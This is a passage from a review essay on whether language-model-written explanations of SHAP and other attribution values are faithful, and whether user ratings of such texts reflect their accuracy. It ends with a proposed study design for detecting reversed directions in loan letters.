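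The printed example shows another weakness in this measure. The forecast is 175.44 kWh and the base value is 152.00, a difference of 23.44, but the five SHAP values in the prompt add up to only 5.35. The missing 18.09 probably belongs to features that the example leaves out. The text still calls last week's consumption the strongest factor, at about 12 kWh. A program that checked the sum before writing the text would have found the discrepancy.

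The prompt's wording mattered less than the choice of language model. The best method had the model write seven drafts and merge them, but it scored only 0.09 points more than a plain instruction and used about seven times as much text. Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes the explanations worse. That conclusion is doubtful because they never tested this method with DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model. If DeepSeek-R1 scored about its usual 4.66 with the plain instruction, the other two models averaged about 4.20 with that instruction, compared with 4.17 with step-by-step reasoning.

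### Three remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger language model | wrong directions range from 29% for the weakest of five models to 1% for the best | occasional errors, and group differences in content and tone |
| A correction loop | texts with reported errors fall from 30 to 3 in 100 | errors that the evaluator misses, and vague wording |
| A program that fixes the directions | no direct test | invented reasons, advice and tone |

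A stronger language model is the simplest remedy for unfaithful texts. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that only richer institutions can afford faithful ones, but at the prices they list, a prompt of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a text of 400 would cost about 0.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, since a lender that doesn't want to send applicants' data to another company may have to run a smaller model itself.

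If a lender sent 10,000 refusals with three reasons each, even a 1.4% error rate would mean about 420 reasons with the wrong direction. The lender should also leave out the protected attributes. When these were left out in the Antwerp study, the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, although 100 cases per dataset are too few to rule out small differences.

A correction loop can reduce the remaining errors and also works with weaker models. It gives the lender a record of the checks. But it only corrects errors in what the evaluator extracts. An explanation can have the right ranks, signs and values and still include unsupported claims, such as that a short loan period would have led to approval, or that few outside job offers suggest a lack of confidence.

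In the third remedy, a program chooses the features and writes every phrase that states a direction, while the language model only joins the phrases. Listing the correct directions in the prompt is not enough. The Antwerp prompts already contained the signs, and Burton and colleagues' model made mistakes even when its input listed the positive and negative features separately. The rule-based critic that He and Martens built takes its corrections from the SHAP table, but the language model still writes the directions.

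For the loan letter, the program could supply the complete clauses "your debt in the highest band raised our estimate" and "your income of 52,000 lowered our estimate", and reject any text that changed either one. The language model could still add that the income was too low to show financial stability, so the program would also have to limit what the model can write between the clauses. Strict limits would make the letter read much like one from a template, but for a refusal that seems a reasonable tradeoff for correct directions.

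## Whether users judge the explanations accurate

Suppose the applicant in the loan example has to rate the accuracy of one sentence from her letter: "Your income of 52,000 lowered our estimate of your risk." She knows what she earns, so she can check the figure. She doesn't know the SHAP value, so she can judge the rest only by whether a lender would see a high income as a good sign. That seems likely, so she will probably call the sentence accurate. She would probably do the same if the SHAP value were +0.08 and the program had reversed the sign.

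What raters can check depends on what they have besides the text:

| The rater also has | She can check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | whether the text is clear, consistent and in line with her expectations |
| The person's record | the feature values |
| The SHAP table and a note on its signs | the features, directions and order, which is faithfulness to the attributions |
| Access to the model | what happens when a feature changes, which is part of faithfulness to the model |

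Studies also differ in which qualities they ask raters to judge. A text can be convincing, clear or useful without being accurate. Even a question about faithfulness measures accuracy only if the rater can check the answer.

### Convincing to lay readers and data scientists

Besides their comprehension test, Martens and colleagues surveyed people's opinions of the texts that GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values. In one survey, 66 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each judged two texts. They saw an overview of the features, the prediction and the text, but no SHAP values. They said the text was a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases.

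Respondents had little basis for judging whether the explanations were accurate. In a printed example, the model predicts that a student will fail mathematics, and the text's summary attributes this to past failures, frequent absences and an active social life. None of these is among the twelve features listed above the text. If respondents saw the same list, they couldn't check whether the student had been absent, let alone whether absences had influenced the model. A lay reader would probably also have believed the text in He and Martens's study that wrongly called a lack of family support a disadvantage.

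The researchers recruited a second group of 36 data scientists from their own contacts, most of them familiar with both charts and models. This group saw the SHAP values and a force plot as well as the text, and found the text convincing in 77.8% of cases. This figure is lower than the first group's, which may mean that people become more critical when they can compare a text with the numbers. But the groups also differed in training and recruitment, so we can't tell from the surveys which difference explains the lower figure.

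Both groups then said whether they agreed with four statements about the texts. The data scientists answered once for their own use and once for a general audience:

| Statement | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
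| Quicker to understand the prediction | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Would like to use the texts | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt more confident with the texts, but 91.7% expected that other people would. They could see the numbers themselves, but recommended the texts most strongly for readers who would not see them. Five of the data scientists objected that the texts made assumptions, and one described a text as "postulating beyond the facts". Another pointed out that it is easier to check a finished story against the numbers than to write one from scratch. This is a good reason to give the texts to data scientists, but it doesn't apply to an applicant who never receives the numbers.

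In the comprehension survey, 72.1% of the 68 respondents preferred the texts to the charts for speed. However, respondents overall took 10.6% longer on average to answer questions with the texts. The difference was not statistically significant, so the texts may not have been slower, but the timings do not support the impression that they were faster.

### Convincing without any explanation

Another survey by Martens and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that "convincing" is a poor measure of accuracy. The 82 respondents in the final sample were shown photographs that a model had misclassified. They first wrote their own account of what had gone wrong, then compared it with one from GPT-4.

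For some of GPT-4's texts, the prompt included a counterfactual, a part of the picture that changed the model's answer when the researchers blurred it. Of the respondents, 75.4% found these texts at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 had no counterfactual and could only guess at the cause, 66.8% still did.

In one photograph, the model had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile. When GPT-4 was given the counterfactual, which showed that blurring a cloud changed the model's answer, it wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. Without the counterfactual, it attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's long shape, for which it had no such evidence. Both explanations sound reasonable, and respondents had no way to tell which one was based on a test.

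Respondents spent an average of 68 seconds writing their own explanation and 5 seconds judging GPT-4's, which is long enough to decide whether it sounds right but hardly long enough to look for reasons to doubt it. Their own explanations were also a low standard for comparison, because the respondents were guessing too.

### Ratings of faithfulness

Some researchers ask about accuracy more directly. In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) compared template texts with texts by Meta's language model Llama 3. Both explained how a neural network had recognised activities, such as walking or lying down, from smartphone sensor data. The attributions came from a version of Integrated Gradients, not SHAP, but turning signed numbers into sentences poses the same problem.

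Twelve people took part, three of whom counted as experts because they rated their own familiarity with explanation methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each participant saw both texts for 12 predictions, alongside plots of the data and attributions, and rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness.

The nine non-experts rated the template texts significantly lower than Llama's on all four measures, including faithfulness. This surprised Pourghasem, because the template copies its features and directions from the attributions, so it can't misreport them. The template also labels every influence it mentions as positive or negative, while Llama's texts put little emphasis on that distinction.

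Pourghasem suggests that the participants' low opinion of the template's clarity affected their other ratings. Some participants may instead have marked the non-experts' template down for what it left out, since it named at most three features, with up to three moments for each. The statistical test seems to treat the 108 pairs of ratings as independent, although only nine people gave them, so the very small p-values make the result look more certain than it is.

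The three experts rated Llama's text and the template's about equally for faithfulness (p = 1.0), even though they found Llama's significantly clearer and more helpful. They may have been able to read the plots and see that the template's text was accurate. Three people are far too few to establish this, but the result fits the idea that raters judge accuracy separately from clarity only when they can check the accuracy.

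An earlier part of the thesis, in which the neural network had to find a single spike in artificial data, supports the same idea. Internal evaluators who had the attribution values scored 20 texts that Llama had written from the full list of values. Faithfulness was 5.00 for the ten cases with a spike but only 2.60 for the ten without one, where nearly all the attributions were close to zero and Llama often claimed important moments that didn't exist. All 20 texts scored a perfect 5.00 for clarity, which is all that a rater without the values could have judged. When Llama received only the attributions above a threshold, faithfulness was 5.00 in both groups.

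Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, also report ratings of faithfulness. Their method, FeatureSHAP, estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's code or summary. It removes parts of the prompt in different combinations and measures how much the output changes. It shows each part's share of the influence as a percentage and a coloured highlight, with no sentences or negative values.

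The researchers recruited 37 people from their academic network, nearly half of them doctoral students, and showed each of them six examples. To measure faithfulness, they asked whether the most intensely highlighted parts were the most important to the output. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both kinds of task, although it was 3 for one code example. Usefulness ratings were similar.

Participants could read the prompt and the output but could not run the language model on a shortened prompt, so they could only compare the highlights with their own view of what ought to matter. Vitale and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the highlights reflect the model's decision process, but they acknowledge that their study relies on people's perceptions and can't show that the highlights match what happens inside the model.

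A separate test in the same paper comes closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers added an irrelevant passage from another prompt in the same collection to each prompt, and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. A good method should attribute almost no influence to such a passage. FeatureSHAP attributed 0.9% to 3.5% to it on average, depending on the task and the model, compared with 15% to 19% when shares were assigned at random.

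They also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the shares from the prompt and output alone, without testing the model. It gave the irrelevant passage between 1.4% and 3.1%, which is nearly as good. An irrelevant passage is easy to recognise from its content, and the human raters may have recognised the important parts in the same way. If so, their agreement with FeatureSHAP shows that the examples were easy and is not evidence that the method measured the model correctly.

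### Acceptance is not accuracy

One participant in the FeatureSHAP survey worried that by relying on the highlights they might "mistakenly accept generated code" that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others. Explanations can make people more willing to accept a model's output, but this is not necessarily a sign of success.

Suppose doctors in a hospital follow a model's advice in 60% of cases when they see a SHAP chart and in 75% when they also get a written explanation. The advice is correct in 80% of cases. If the text raises acceptance equally for correct and incorrect advice, the doctors follow 12 more correct recommendations and 3 more incorrect ones per 100 cases. Patients may well benefit overall, but a text that gave the wrong reasons for every patient could produce the same figures if the doctors found it persuasive.

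Comparing doctors' acceptance of correct advice with their acceptance of wrong advice would be more informative. An accurate explanation of a bad prediction should sometimes make a doctor suspicious, for example by showing that the model relied on an irrelevant measurement. A text that plays down such reasons would make doctors more likely to accept advice they should reject.

People can also understand a decision better without agreeing with it more often, so understanding and acceptance need to be measured separately. In the comprehension survey by Martens and colleagues, respondents made their own credit decision after seeing the explanation. They agreed with the model in 44.1% of cases whether the explanation was a text or a chart, although the text had led to far more correct answers about the main reasons.

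### Whether ratings predict performance

If people can tell which explanations help them, those who rate an explanation highly should also be better at predicting what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

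The researchers measured simulatability in two ways. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for a changed version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

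The study's design makes its results easier to trust than those of many similar tests. Participants never saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, so the explanation could not give away the answer. The researchers also chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, so participants gained no advantage from just recognising a negative review.

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7 in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The study did not include SHAP. It compared LIME and Anchors with three other methods. Prototypes show a similar case from the training data, decision-boundary explanations show a series of changes that reverses the output, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the average ratings and the change in correct predictions, in percentage points, over both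 tests:

| Method | Rating, reviews | Change, reviews | Rating, income | Change, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototypes | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchors | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

LIME had the highest rating for the income data and also produced the only significant improvement in the table, so participants' opinions were not always misleading. But they rated the composite almost as highly, and it hardly helped them, perhaps because four explanations together look thorough but are too much to use.

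Hase and Bansal also checked whether the rating of each explanation predicted a correct answer on the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction (95% interval). For the income data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Both intervals include zero, so they found no evidence that ratings predicted performance.

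They point out that their results do not rule out a relationship between ratings and performance. Their intervals include a substantial one, since five percentage points per step would add up to about 30 over the whole scale. A fair conclusion is that nobody should use ratings in place of a performance test without first showing that the two are correlated.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can seem informative but not help people predict the model's output. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. Participants then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave them no information about the new sentence.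 With all methods combined, only 7 of 13 answers were correct after participants had seen the explanations.

### Rated most useful, followed by worse predictions

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found a clearer conflict between opinion and performance. The detectors they studied decide whether a person or a language model wrote a document. This task is harder for readers than judging film reviews because most people don't know which words or constructions a detector might rely on.

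The 36 participants were computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw explanations from only one method. As in the forward test by Hase and Bansal, participants predicted the detector's decisions before and after studying explanations of other documents. They also rated on a five-point scale whether an explanation would help them do better in the second round:

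| Method | Correct before | Correct after | "Will help me do better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

Only participants who saw LIME tended to expect an improvement, but their scores fell by almost ten percentage points. (Schoenegger and colleagues report a 13.12% fall, relative to the starting score.) Participants who saw SHAP tended not to expect an improvement, and their scores rose slightly, though not significantly. LIME also had the highest ratings for showing why the detector made a decision and how it worked.

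This may be partly because LIME's explanations described the detectors badly. In one automatic test, the researchers mixed human-written and machine-written sentences in the same document. If the detector called a mixed document machine-written, the most important word in the explanation should come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP's explanations met this condition for 69% of the documents and LIME's for 55%, no better than random importance scores (57%). LIME and SHAP were much closer in a second test, which removed the most important words and measured the effect on the detector.

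The explanations' length is another possible reason. LIME showed the ten most influential words, while SHAP gave every word a score. A short list is easier to read and may feel more useful, even when it leaves out most of what influenced the detector. The researchers consider this plausible but could not test it, because length always changed with the method.

The result needs some caution. If the participants were evenly divided, only 12 saw LIME. The test behind the p-value of 0.006 compares pairs of answers and doesn't appear to account for each person giving many of them. No group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so practice or tiredness may have changed the scores. But these would probably have affected all three groups alike, and only the LIME group got clearly worse.

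Ratings also did not match performance in the experiment by Feldhus and colleagues, where people who guessed wrongly about a news article still found GPT-3.5's texts easy to understand.

### Expectations and manipulated explanations

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP charts for a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run before the main study, participants relied on their own ideas about features with names such as "crime rate" instead of reading what the chart showed. The researchers therefore renamed the five features F1 to F5.

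The names were hidden, so the 46 participants in the main study had to rely on the charts. All had experience with data science or machine learning, though most were new to explanation methods. Participants who saw SHAP explanations understood them significantly less well when a case was close to the boundary between two classes. This matters for lending, because applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff have the most to gain from understanding why. Participants got better at predicting the model's output when they also saw explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactual cases.

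A lender can't call income "F3" in a letter, so readers will always bring their expectations to it. Jalali and colleagues also review earlier studies that showed people manipulated explanations. They report that such explanations can increase trust in a biased model, and that people lose trust when an explanation doesn't match how they would decide themselves. Readers could therefore trust a false reason more than a true one if the false reason is closer to what they expect.

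Most of the reviewed studies used images or text, not tables of personal data. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some of the highlighting on simple curves was in the wrong place, but the experiment measured how these errors affected predictions, not whether people noticed them. To find out how often readers notice when a loan letter gives the wrong direction for a factor's effect, researchers would have to plant such errors in letters and count how many readers catch.

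### A design that separates perceived from actual accuracy

The study would need statements known to be right or wrong. Researchers could train a model on the German Credit data, compute SHAP values against a stated background set, and discard every feature whose sign is unreliable. They would then use a template to write a correct version of each letter and a second version that is identical except that the stated direction of one feature's effect is reversed.

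The choice of features matters most in the design. Half should have a direction that people expect, and half a direction that surprises them. The German Credit data has examples of both. In the Antwerp study of five language models, having no checking account sounded bad but counted in the applicant's favour. A separate group could say in advance which direction they expect for each feature.

Suppose that a reader has only the text and judges it entirely by her expectations. She marks 10% of the expected statements and 70% of the surprising ones as wrong, whether or not they are:

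| | Text gives the expected direction | Text gives the surprising direction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 10% marked wrong | 70% marked wrong | 40% |
| Reversed text | 10% marked wrong | 70% marked wrong | 40% |

Let $H$ be the share of reversed statements that she marks as wrong, and $F$ the share of correct statements that she marks as wrong. Her ability to detect errors is

$$D=H-F=0.40-0.40=0$$

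If the researchers had used only features with the expected direction, every correct statement would have sounded right and every reversed one odd. The same reader would then have scored $D=0.70-0.10=0.60$ and appeared to be good at detecting errors, even though she knew nothing about the model.

Three groups should read the same letters. The first would get only the text, the second would also get the applicant's record, and the third would get the text, the record, and the SHAP table with a note on its signs. $D$ should be close to zero in the first two groups. A careful reader in the third could use the table to find every reversed direction. If $D$ were close to zero in that group too, adding a table to the letter would do little to protect applicants from these errors.

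Everyone would also rate each letter for clarity, persuasiveness and accuracy. The gap in accuracy ratings between correct and reversed letters matters more than the average rating. If readers gave both versions 4.3 out of 5, the high score would show only that they trusted the letters. A language model could rewrite half of the letters without changing the stated directions, and the researchers would check every rewrite by hand. Comparing the rewritten letters with the others would show whether fluent wording alone raises the accuracy rating, as the ratings in Pourghasem's thesis suggest.

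These measurements test only whether the explanations match the attributions. To test what readers learn about the model, the researchers would change one feature of an applicant and ask readers to predict the model's new decision. As in the study by Hase and Bansal, half of the changes should reverse the decision, and readers should not be able to find the correct answers by common sense alone. A control group would make the same predictions without explanations.

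Some of the letters should match the SHAP values but still be worded in a way that could lead readers to a wrong prediction. In the loan example, where the debt scale is peaked, a reader with the table could correctly rate "your debt raised our estimate" as accurate and then wrongly predict that moving down one band would help. Her rating and detection score would both be good, so only her prediction would reveal the misunderstanding.

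The study would have to be larger than most of those described here. If readers mark 40% of correct statements as wrong, researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% for reversed statements at the 5% significance level. If each reader judged eight of each kind and her answers were slightly correlated (0.1), the number of judgements needed would grow by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. That gives about 82 readers in each of three groups, or 246 in all. The estimate is cautious because each reader judges both kinds of statement, and comparing her answers with each other removes some of the variation.

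Warning participants that some letters contain errors would make them more suspicious than real applicants are. The first letter should therefore come without a warning, followed by an open question such as "Is there anything in this letter that you would challenge?" The answers would show how many people notice a wrong direction without being told to look for one. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* wanted explanations to help in contesting a decision, and the answers would reflect that aim more closely than a rating would.
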